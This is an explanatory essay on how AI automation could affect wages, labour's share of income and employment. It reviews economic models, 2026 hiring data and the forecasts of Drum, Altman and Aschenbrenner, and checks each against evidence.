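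Someone also has to check the results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification holds back growth more than the cost of automation does. For example, if a report takes an analyst four hours to write, and AI can draft it in a minute but the analyst needs an hour to check it, the analyst can finish four times as many reports. Having a thousand times as many chips would not raise that number, because each report would still need an hour of checking.

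### What one unautomated task does

Checking is an example of a *bottleneck*, a task that limits total output because more of the other tasks cannot make up for it. Suppose an economy has two workers who produce houses. One draws the plans, the other does the building, and

output = 2 / (1/plans + 1/building)

The two tasks are complements, so extra plans are of limited use without extra building. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as do the simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024).

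If AI raises the supply of plans from 1 unit to 100, output rises only from 1 to 1.98, and even a million units would not bring it above 2. The outcome depends heavily on whether the planner can become a builder. In the table, the wage is what one more unit of work would add to output.

| | Plans | Building | Output | Wage for planning | Wage for building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
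| AI draws plans, planner cannot switch | 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |
| AI draws plans, planner becomes a builder | 100 | 2 | 3.92 | – | 1.92 |

In both cases with AI, at least 98% of income goes to builders, because building is now scarce. So automating most tasks can be very good for people who do the remaining ones. But once machines can build too, output grows in proportion to the number of machines, and a human builder earns no more than a machine that does the same work.

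With many tasks instead of two, the limits are higher. If machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and nobody changes jobs, output can rise at most tenfold. If all workers move into the remaining 10%, it can rise a hundredfold.

Epoch AI's simulation model, *GATE* (2025), uses the same kind of formula and lets users choose between these two extremes. In the model, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" do them. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The model therefore calculates the growth of compute, which most economists take as given.

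GATE does not calculate wages, prices or interest rates, so it cannot show what happens to workers' incomes. Its growth estimates could be too low because it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research outside computing, or too high because it leaves out a possible shortage of training data. It also does not distinguish office work from physical work, although AI has made slower progress with physical work.

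### Wages in a race with capital

In the simplest economic models, machines are just extra workers. *Y* is output in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which gives the formula

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings, *L* is human labour and *M* is machines that can do anything a person can. Adding machines lowers wages in the same way as adding people who bring no capital with them.

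In Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome depends on how fast automation happens. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that the compute needed for the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their wages. But the economy also accumulates capital, including computers, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

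Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per human task:

*K* / Φ > *L* / (1 − Φ)

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and with machines able to do 61% of tasks, a share called Φ. If capital stayed at that level, labour would stop being scarce when Φ reached 82%. There would then be too many workers for the remaining 18% of tasks, and some would have to compete with machines. On Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage would have fallen by 64%, from about 1.4 to 0.5.

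They simulate four scenarios. Two end in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
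| Bout of automation | many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output eventually grows 18% a year in both AGI scenarios, so wages collapse in an economy that is getting rich very fast.

If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, automation can be good for workers up to a point. With the same parameters, wages grow fastest when 9% of the remaining tasks are automated each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly but labour's share of income approaches 100%, because human work is the bottleneck. Above 18%, the economy cannot accumulate capital fast enough, wages collapse and labour's share approaches zero. The model can therefore support either side of the debate, and nobody has good measurements of the pace of automation or the number of very hard tasks.

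Adding a scarce natural resource to Korinek and Suh's model makes things worse for workers. If the resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Automating research has the opposite effect and can raise wages along with everything else.

### When compute sets the wage

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks where the economy ends up if AGI exists and compute keeps growing without limit. His key distinction is between bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, and supplementary work, such as the arts or hospitality, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. Under these conditions, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

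A worker is then worth the compute that the worker saves. If the chips needed to do an accountant's job rent for $20 an hour, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. Output keeps growing with compute but this limit does not, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo gives an upper bound for it:

labour's share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute, the computing power machines would need to replicate everyone's work, is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s at Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. That is about 180 times the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Even if AGI had existed then, the lower bound on the human share of work would have been over 99%. With compute growing 2.6× a year, the bound would fall to 50% after about five and a half years and to 10% after almost eight. Carlsmith's main range of estimates shifts these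 dates by nearly five years in either direction. Physical work would also require robots.

Restrepo also finds that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This argument holds if workers need only their own labour, but in reality they would also have to outbid AI companies for land and equipment. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in that case, though he expects AGI to make such resources more plentiful.

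In both models, wages can fall no lower than what people would produce without capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse to that level. Restrepo's economy starts without capital, so his workers' wages are already at that level and cannot fall further. Most people today work with a great deal of capital, so that level is far below what they earn now.

How fast compute grows also affects how abruptly wages change. If chips are scarce, companies automate a task only once they can afford the compute, so wages adjust gradually. If chips are plentiful, companies automate a task as soon as the software works, and the wages of the people who did it can drop suddenly. Epoch AI's figures for supply and demand suggest that chips are scarce at the moment, which would give workers some time to adjust.

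Critics have mostly disputed Restrepo's assumption that AI can do all work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes instead that machines cannot do one essential physical task. In its main case, physical and cognitive work each earn a fixed share of income. If the physical share is 30%, workers keep 30% of income however much compute there is, and their wages grow with the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* objects that people will still have to set goals, verify results and take legal responsibility. These are good reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive soon or do everything, but they don't undermine Restrepo's reasoning about what would happen if it could do all work.

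### Would people still pay for people?

Labour's share could stay high even if machines could do everything, because people may want some things only from other people. Philip Trammell, an economist who works on the long-run effects of AI, explores this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

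*K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human performance, such as live music. In this formula, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human performance only 1. Even so, labour's share of income rises as machine-made goods become more plentiful. If each person gets one unit of human performance, labour earns 9% of income with one unit of machine-made goods, 52% with five units and 99% with ten. This is because extra machine-made goods eventually become worth almost nothing to people, while human performance stays as scarce as before.

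Standard growth models rarely allow for this, because they combine everything people buy into a single "output". Trammell nevertheless concludes that labour's share will probably fall towards zero. His main reason is that the formula treats machine-made goods as one product, but companies keep inventing new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, although nobody else can make it, because competitors developed other drinks that people liked as much.

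Time is another reason, because a concert takes up an evening, and if machines can offer a much better evening, people might skip the concert even if it were free. Land and other resources will also stay scarce and could absorb the income instead. Trammell cites Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budget on labour-intensive goods. But labour's share of US income still fell as the country got richer, because technology created so many new uses for capital.

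The drinks comparison is only suggestive, because Coca-Cola's rivals sell a similar experience, and it is unclear whether machines can substitute for human company in the same way. Trammell accepts that they might not. Wages can also rise while labor's share of income falls, as long as total income grows faster. But a falling share does imply that most income goes to the owners of machines, which is why some people want governments to redistribute it.

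### A much smaller estimate

All these models concern economies in which machines can do most or all work. For the next ten years, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within a decade, and that doing so would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14%:

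0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

This is the productivity gain over the whole decade. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53% because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year by putting other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula. Their median result was about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. The 23% looks especially dated, because it comes from a study of the cost of computer vision, and the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. But even if companies could profitably automate every task in Acemoglu's 20%, the formula would give only 2.9% over the decade. Growth like that in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios would require AI to do far more than a fifth of all tasks. Acemoglu's formula cannot show whether AI will do so, because the share of tasks is one of its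 inputs.

### Jobs in 2026

So far, employment data shows a change mainly in the hiring of young people. That change is much smaller than we would expect if AI were already doing the work of tens of millions of people.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of records from the American payroll company ADP. The study covers the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

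Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

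Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. Young people's job losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and employment has not followed the same pattern where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why beginners suffer most.

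The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed and adjusted for differences between them. This analysis uses firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
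| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but adjusting for education roughly halves it. With all three adjustments, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3, which includes zero. The smaller gap could mean that young graduates face a bad job market for reasons unrelated to AI, or that adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what people learn in college.

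Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. However, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is probably responsible for some of it, but 19% is a poor estimate of how much.

In *Generative AI*, a study the Banque de France published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues similarly report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

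That does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs each year, because fewer contracts are ending too. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Young people who want a first job can still be much worse off, because a labour market with little hiring and little firing protects people who already have jobs.

Call centres are a likely place for larger effects, because customer service consists largely of conversations that a language model can hold. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that in the same ADP data, employment of young customer service representatives fell after ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones stayed fairly stable or grew. Even in this occupation, employers have not replaced staff across the board.

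Researchers disagree about whether layoffs have begun. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that departures fell at least as much among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI as among those in the least exposed. But they also cite Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies' use of AI remains modest.

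Companies expect a larger effect soon. Genre and Parpais analysed a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms from early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. Firms expect it to raise productivity further and reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but they do not expect to cut their prices much. One of the main ways automation has created jobs in the past is by lowering prices, which attracts new customers. If the firms are right, this effect will be small.

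## Arguments that machines will take most jobs, so income must be shared differently

Kevin Drum thought AI would end almost all paid work by about 2060, far beyond the moderate job losses that French firms predict. He concluded that governments must find a way to give people an income that doesn't depend on a job. His argument is easier to check than most because he dated nearly every step.

Drum made this case twice. *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please don't fire us?* (2013) was mostly about the arrival of AI, and his 2017 article in Mother Jones was mostly about jobs and income. In Mother Jones he called the 2013 article a "provocation", and in Mother Jones' *Robots* he admitted that the case is speculative either way.

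### Drum's premises

Put together, the two articles contain this argument:

1. Computing power doubles every couple of years, and its total will keep growing for many years even if Moore's law ends.
2. A machine with the computing power of a human brain, 10 to 50 petaFLOP/s, can be as intelligent as a person if it has the right software.
3. Once such machines are cheap, programmers will find that software.
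4. Machines as capable as people will do the old jobs and also any new ones.
5. Employers will prefer them, because they cost less and can work 168 hours a week.
6. Wage earners will then lose their income while the machines' owners get richer, so governments have to separate income from work.

To explain why people had not noticed the growth, Drum put dates on his picture of Lake Michigan filling with water, starting with one ounce in 1940. In the passage that *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology* quotes, the lake contains about a gallon in 1950 and 16,000 gallons, enough to fill a suburban swimming pool, in 1970. In 2010 there are still only a few inches of water here and there. The water is about 40 feet deep by 2020, and the lake is full by 2025.

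The lake holds roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ fluid ounces, so filling it takes about 57 doublings. At Drum's pace of one doubling every eighteen months, that takes 85 years. At one every two years, the usual pace for Moore's law, it takes 114 years, and the lake fills in 2054 instead of 2025. The size of the lake matters much less, since one ten times as large would take only five more years at Drum's pace. The picture is a good illustration of why exponential growth surprises people, but using it to predict a date requires knowing the pace decades ahead.

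In 2017 Drum applied the same reasoning to the brain. He expected visible progress towards AI from about 2025, computers with a tenth of the brain's power by 2035, and computers with all of it by 2045, along with full human-level AI. But he also wrote that the fastest computer of 2017 already had about the brain's raw power, and that the cost of this much power would probably fall from more than $100 million to less than $1 million in ten years. These claims are consistent only if the 2045 date refers to a cheap computer. If the price halves every two years, a computer that costs $1 million in 2027 would cost about $2,000 in 2045, the price of a good personal computer.

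Drum expected the last stage of machines' progress to feel sudden, with machines going from a thousandth of human brainpower to full human brainpower in a "relative blink of an eye". That takes ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years at the pace of Moore's law.

Drum took his dates for job losses from a survey of machine-learning researchers by a team from Oxford and Yale, not from the hardware curve. The researchers surveyed estimated that machines could fully take over transcription, translation, commercial driving and retail sales during the 2020s. Drum inferred that all routine jobs, nearly half of the US labour force, could be gone by the mid-2030s. On his timetable, machines would then have only a tenth of a brain's power, but he thought they could still do these jobs because routine work doesn't need full human-level AI. Surgeons, novelists and police officers would follow in the 2040s, and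 by 2060 AI could do any task.

### The evidence from past automation

The usual objection is that earlier machines created as many jobs as they destroyed. Drum replied that people could move from weaving cloth to tending looms because the looms couldn't tend themselves, whereas machines as intelligent as people could tend themselves. He is right that new jobs offer no protection if machines can do them more cheaply, but a machine that can do a job isn't necessarily cheaper than a person. In Restrepo's model, scarce chips would keep people employed for some time even after AI could do everything.

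Brookings' *For the last time robots do not cause unemployment*, which names Drum's essay as an influential example of technophobia, points to a period in which the fastest computer became a billion times faster, median household income rose about 75%, and unemployment was no higher than 5%. A billion-fold increase is about 30 doublings, and Drum would answer that they all took place at the bottom of the lake, where they could not have affected employment. The history is consistent with both views, so it can't show which is right.

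Drum also thought automation had been affecting the economy slightly since about 2000. The share of Americans with jobs had fallen, middle-class wages had flattened, and workers were getting less than their traditional 70% or so of national income. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, blames the labour market's problems on policy decisions about globalisation, collective bargaining and labour standards. Drum conceded that each trend might have another explanation, and he had no way to separate the effect of automation from the rest.

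### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Drum's first article with *Robots will take our jobs, but it's hard to say when*, published in Quartz. He agreed with Drum's main conclusion but rejected the date. He noted that Drum had spent at least ten paragraphs on Moore's law and one sentence on the difficulty of writing the software.

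Muehlhauser took his main point from the economist Robin Hanson, who warns in his blog post *Robot Econ Primer* against predicting when AI will arrive from the year when a million dollars of hardware matches the human brain. Muehlhauser gives the example of the honeybee. Computers had long since matched a bee's brain, but nobody could build a tiny robot that finds its own energy in the wild and builds a home with others. Hanson later made the same argument about insects generally in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thinks their intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, which is harder to copy than any single skill.

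Muehlhauser saw uncertainty in both directions. He thought software progress might slow down, or that a breakthrough might make some methods many orders of magnitude more efficient. Governments might restrict AI to prevent unemployment, or race each other to build it.

Drum's best answer, in 2017, was that cheap hardware helps people find the software, because thousands of teams can experiment on machines as powerful as a brain. The success of large language models supports him, but it doesn't provide a date. Neither does his comparison, in Mother Jones' *The AI Revolution Is Coming*, of the AI of 2017 to Thomas Newcomen's inefficient steam engine of 1712, which people could laugh at until James Watt improved it. Nobody in 1712 could have predicted from a chart of engine power that Watt would patent his improvement in 1769.

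### How Drum's dates have held up

Drum's hardware forecast was good. An H100 does about one petaFLOP/s, so matching his figure for the brain takes 10 to 50 of them. At roughly $25,000 each, they cost $250,000 to $1.25 million. At Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's newer B300, the same computing power costs about $170,000 to $860,000, which is below the $1 million Drum forecast and comes a year earlier than he expected.

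These prices are for 16-bit operations, but Drum was using rankings of the world's fastest computers, which are based on 64-bit operations. An H100 does at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so the same computing power would take 150 to 750 chips and cost $4 million to $19 million. By that measure, Drum was too optimistic. But the 16-bit figure is fairer for his purpose, because AI models work well with 16-bit numbers.

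| What Drum expected | When | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-level hardware for under $1 million | about 2027 | achieved at 16 bits |
| Visible progress towards AI | from about 2025 | came earlier |
| Millions of truck drivers out of work | within a few years of 2017 | has not happened |
| First job losses to AI | by about 2027 | some signs among young workers |
| Routine jobs gone | mid-2030s | far off the necessary pace |
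| Full human-level AI | about 2045 | still open |

AI became capable sooner than Drum expected. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and by early 2025 a model could answer three-quarters of a set of PhD-level science questions. Language models learned to write, program and answer scientific questions while people still drove nearly all trucks. Drum had expected the reverse order, with routine physical and mental work going first and novelists safe until the 2040s.

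Drum's dates for job losses look much too early. For half of all jobs to disappear by 2035, with nobody finding other work, employment would have to fall by about 7% a year. American payroll employment grew by about 6% in total between late 2022 and mid-2026. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor whom Drum quotes, expected AI to replace half of human jobs by about 2027, which now seems impossible.

Drum could reply that the losses will come late and all at once, but the computing power his argument relies on is already available. Suppose an employer buys a brain's worth, 10 to 50 H100s, uses them for five years and pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Including cooling, that costs about $65,000 to $325,000 a year. Running 168 hours a week, the machine could replace about four full-time workers, at $15,000 to $77,000 each per year. Many American wages are in that range or above it. If a brain's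 worth of computing power were enough to do a person's job, employers would already have a strong reason to replace people on a large scale.

Drum underestimated what AI could do by now and overestimated how quickly it would affect jobs. He assumed that workers would be dismissed almost as soon as machines could do their jobs, but people remain employed because the machines are unreliable, their work needs checking, and some tasks have not been automated. This judgement applies only to his dates so far, and rapid change in the early 2030s could still prove the later ones right.

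### The second half of the chessboard

Drum based his lake analogy on an older story that Ray Kurzweil had popularized among technology writers. In it, an emperor agrees to reward the inventor of chess with rice: a single grain for the first square of the board, and twice as many for each square as for the one before. After 32 squares he owes about 4 billion grains, the harvest of one large field. Filling the second half of the board would take a pile of rice bigger than Mount Everest.

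Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), in *Race Against The Machine*, used the story to explain why computers had suddenly begun to drive cars and win quiz shows. McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age*, a talk with the title of their later book, put a date on the halfway point:

1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006

The calculation starts in 1958, when the US government began to track spending on information technology, and assumes that computing power doubles every 1.5 years. On those assumptions, the 32nd doubling comes in 2006. It comes in 2022 if the doubling time is two years, or in 1988 if the doubling time stays at 1.5 years but the count starts in 1940, as Drum's does.

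None of these years has any special meaning. Each square holds more rice than all the earlier squares combined, and this is as true at square 20 as at square 40. The pours into Drum's lake follow the same pattern. The emperor gets into trouble when he runs out of rice, which depends on how much he has stored, not on whether he has reached the middle of the board. Drum's lake is the better image because it has a fixed size. For AI, the equivalent would be the computing power a given job requires, which nobody knows in advance.

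Brynjolfsson and McAfee drew a milder conclusion than Drum. They wanted entrepreneurs to invent ways for people to work with machines, and schools to teach the skills that machines lack. This advice doesn't depend on a predicted date, but it assumes that people will remain better than machines at something valuable. In 2012 their examples were intuition, creativity and work outside a narrow domain, and language models have since made those examples less convincing. But they also overestimated machines, writing that engineers had "largely" met the challenge of driving in traffic, which was years too early.

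The British writer Calum Chace projects this growth further ahead. He expects the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow 100-fold in ten years and a million-fold in thirty, which requires a doubling every eighteen months. At the long-run average of 35% a year, it would grow only about 8,000-fold in thirty years. Even at the recent rate of 49% a year for AI chips, it would grow about 160,000-fold. Chace accepts that machines' ability does not rise in proportion to computing power, but he still describes machines a million times more capable than today's.

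Chace thinks robot taxes would stifle innovation and that a basic income would leave people poor. He would rather speed up automation so that housing, clothes and energy become cheap enough for small transfers to give everyone a good life. Governments could start speeding it up at any time, but this helps people who lose their jobs only if prices fall before their wages stop.

### Altman's tax on companies and land

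Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most specific proposal. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that software would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything, including scientific discovery, in the decades after that. The five-year forecast has come true, and AI has begun to make mathematical discoveries well ahead of his schedule.

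Altman expected cheap machine labour to lower the price of everything else. He asks readers to imagine a world where housing, education, food and clothing halve in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $390 after twenty years. That can't happen while the land under the house gets more expensive, as Altman also expects. The economist William Gale raised a related problem in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), noting that a haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago and that health care and education also depend heavily on human contact.

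Altman's remedy is an American Equity Fund. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would get an equal part of both. His calculation for a decade later goes like this:

- US companies are worth $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion, and both double, to $160 trillion.
- The tax itself lowers these values by 15%, to $136 trillion.
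- A tax of 2.5% raises $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

This result hardly depends on AI. Altman says companies have at least doubled in value every decade over the past century, though he assumes land values will grow somewhat faster than usual. Even with no growth, the payment would be about $6,800.

He also allowed for his timing being wrong. The tax would start low and reach the full 2.5% only when GDP had grown 50% since the law passed. The US economy last took 13 years to grow that much. At 18% a year, the eventual growth rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would take two and a half years. But GDP doesn't measure what happens to workers. Wages could collapse before the economy had grown by half, or the full tax could take effect when nobody had lost a job.

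Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but worried that people could avoid the tax by moving their money into gold, art and yachts. Altman told the same GovAI audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said his economic and policy ones were "probably bad".

### Which remedies depend on the date

Drum listed seven options without choosing one:

- a larger welfare state, with unlimited unemployment insurance and free health care;
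- a modest universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone;
- a basic income high enough to live on comfortably;
- a tax on robots;
- state ownership of all intelligent robots, whose services the government would auction to companies;
- a tax of 90% on all income;
- high taxes on wealth that stays scarce, such as beachfront property and original Rembrandts.

Drum dismissed a larger welfare state as a refusal to accept that work was ending, but it is the option least affected by a bad forecast. Unemployment insurance pays out only when people are out of work, so a government that extended it twenty years too early would rarely have to pay the added benefits.

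State ownership of robots and a 90% tax both depend on a nearly correct forecast of when machines will take most jobs. While the economy still runs on human effort, such a tax would discourage people from working, and the government would have few intelligent robots to auction. A robot tax is useful only during the transition, when it might slow job losses. Drum himself thought it would push robot labour abroad unless every country adopted it. Gale called it a really bad idea because nobody can define a robot, given that washing machines and copies of Windows also save labour.

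A small basic income would be affordable sooner than a large one. Paying 250 million adults $13,500 each would cost about 11% of today's US GDP. That would require a very large tax increase now, but a much smaller one if AI doubled the size of the economy. Gale supports a basic income on top of existing benefits even without considering AI, so his case doesn't depend on Drum's dates or any forecast of computing power.

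## Arguments that governments must act within years

Under Drum's timetable, governments had decades to find a replacement for wages. Since 2024, several writers have argued that the decisive years will come much sooner, around 2030 or earlier. They worry less about unemployment than about AI taking over AI research, because progress could then become too fast for laws and institutions to keep up. Governments often have a different reason to hurry. They believe a country must build data centres quickly or fall behind.

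### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for haste in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated the growth of effective compute and argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the US government would take charge of developing it soon afterwards. He drew on public information, his own ideas and what he calls "SF-gossip". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that he relies on a lot of speculation and has founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He therefore stands to gain if investors share his view.

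In his first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude. He expects half an order of magnitude a year from training compute and another half from better algorithms. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so effective compute would grow tenfold every year. His estimates, in orders of magnitude, are:

| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
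|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | raw model to chatbot (no figure) | chatbot to agent (no figure) |

The end of 2027 is four and three-quarter years after GPT-4's release, so tenfold yearly growth in effective compute gives 4.75 orders of magnitude, close to his best guess. Effective compute grew by about as much between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He compares the resulting progress to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and he expects the next increase to bring AI to the level of an expert with a doctorate. But training compute supplied most of the earlier growth and would supply only about half of the next increase, so the forecast depends more on progress in algorithms, which is harder to measure.

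Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it time to reason before it answers. On one set of agent tasks, better training and tools raised the success rate of the same underlying GPT-4 model from 5% to nearly 40%. He thought agents could replace office workers once they could learn a company's background, use a computer and stay on a task for weeks. He assumed a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, which makes a 40-hour week 240,000 tokens. The models of 2024 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens.

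Aschenbrenner writes that his forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Training compute follows such a line, but the trend for algorithms is less certain because the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods. He calls unhobbling the hardest part to quantify and gives no trend line for it. The measurements stop at effective compute. The school ages he assigns to models are his own impressions, and his claim about models doing an AI researcher's job is a judgement. He grants that the error bars are large and that AI could stall if developers run out of data.

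He has a better argument for paying attention to this decade. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. Suppose it needs between 0 and 12 more orders of magnitude, with every value equally likely. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, each year has an 8% chance of reaching AGI. Once companies can no longer raise their budgets so fast, growth might fall to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, and the yearly chance would fall to 2%. This is a good reason to think AGI is more likely to arrive in a fast year than in a slow one, but it doesn't make any particular year likely. If the range is 0 to 30, the yearly chance is only 3% even during the fast period, and nobody can tell from data on compute which range is right.

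### The national project

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and work with the Department of Defense much as Boeing does, rather than the army employing AI researchers. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

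His reasons are mostly military. He thinks private companies cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thinks competing companies would skip safety work that a single project could pause to do, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow.

Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. On his account, government choices still matter, because he expects the project to come late and thinks it could go badly. He compares the situation to February 2020, when few officials took Covid seriously, and to the development of the atomic bomb. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got just $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale programme did not begin until December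 1941.

The Covid comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI has no known threshold comparable to the number of hospital beds. Aschenbrenner also picked two cases in which the government eventually mobilised. To estimate how likely mobilisation is, he would also need to count the threats that governments kept neglecting.

### How his forecasts have held up

In June 2025, a year after Aschenbrenner published his growth rates, an audit projected each rate forward to mid-2025 and checked how far the projections were from public data.

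| | Forecast for 2025 | Audit's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.2× a year since GPT-4 | xAI's Grok 3 at twice the trend, recent OpenAI and Anthropic models at a third to a half of it |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100s | 100,000–150,000 |
| AI investment | $300 billion | about $320 billion planned by four companies, not all for AI |
| AI chips made | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
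| AI's share of US electricity | 3% | 2.3–2.9%, including capacity not yet running |

Most of these figures are close to the forecast, and the largest gap has since closed. Aschenbrenner expected a cluster of about a million H100s in 2026, and by November the largest data centre had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though a single training run may not use them all. His revenue forecast has been the least accurate. He expected a big technology company to earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, but that spring even a generous estimate was about $60 billion.

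The audit also found that algorithms were improving at about the predicted pace, but it used the wrong time period. It multiplied the savings that researchers had reported for individual methods, got a total improvement of 3.5- to 10-fold since GPT-4, and spread this over 15 months, for a rate of 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. GPT-4 had been out for 27 months by then, so the correct range is 0.24 to 0.44, below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Even that may be too high, because large training runs rarely adopt the methods with the biggest reported savings. However, Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2× to 6× a year, or 0.3 to 0.8 orders of magnitude, which includes his figure.

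A scorecard from mid-2026 covered more of the essay series. Its author graded eight predictions and stated in advance what evidence would change each grade:

- on track: AI that outperforms many college graduates, the growth of effective compute, and the surge in investment;
- wrong: the prediction that openly available models would fade;
- open: AGI by 2027 and the government project;
- too early to grade: the intelligence explosion and superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people.

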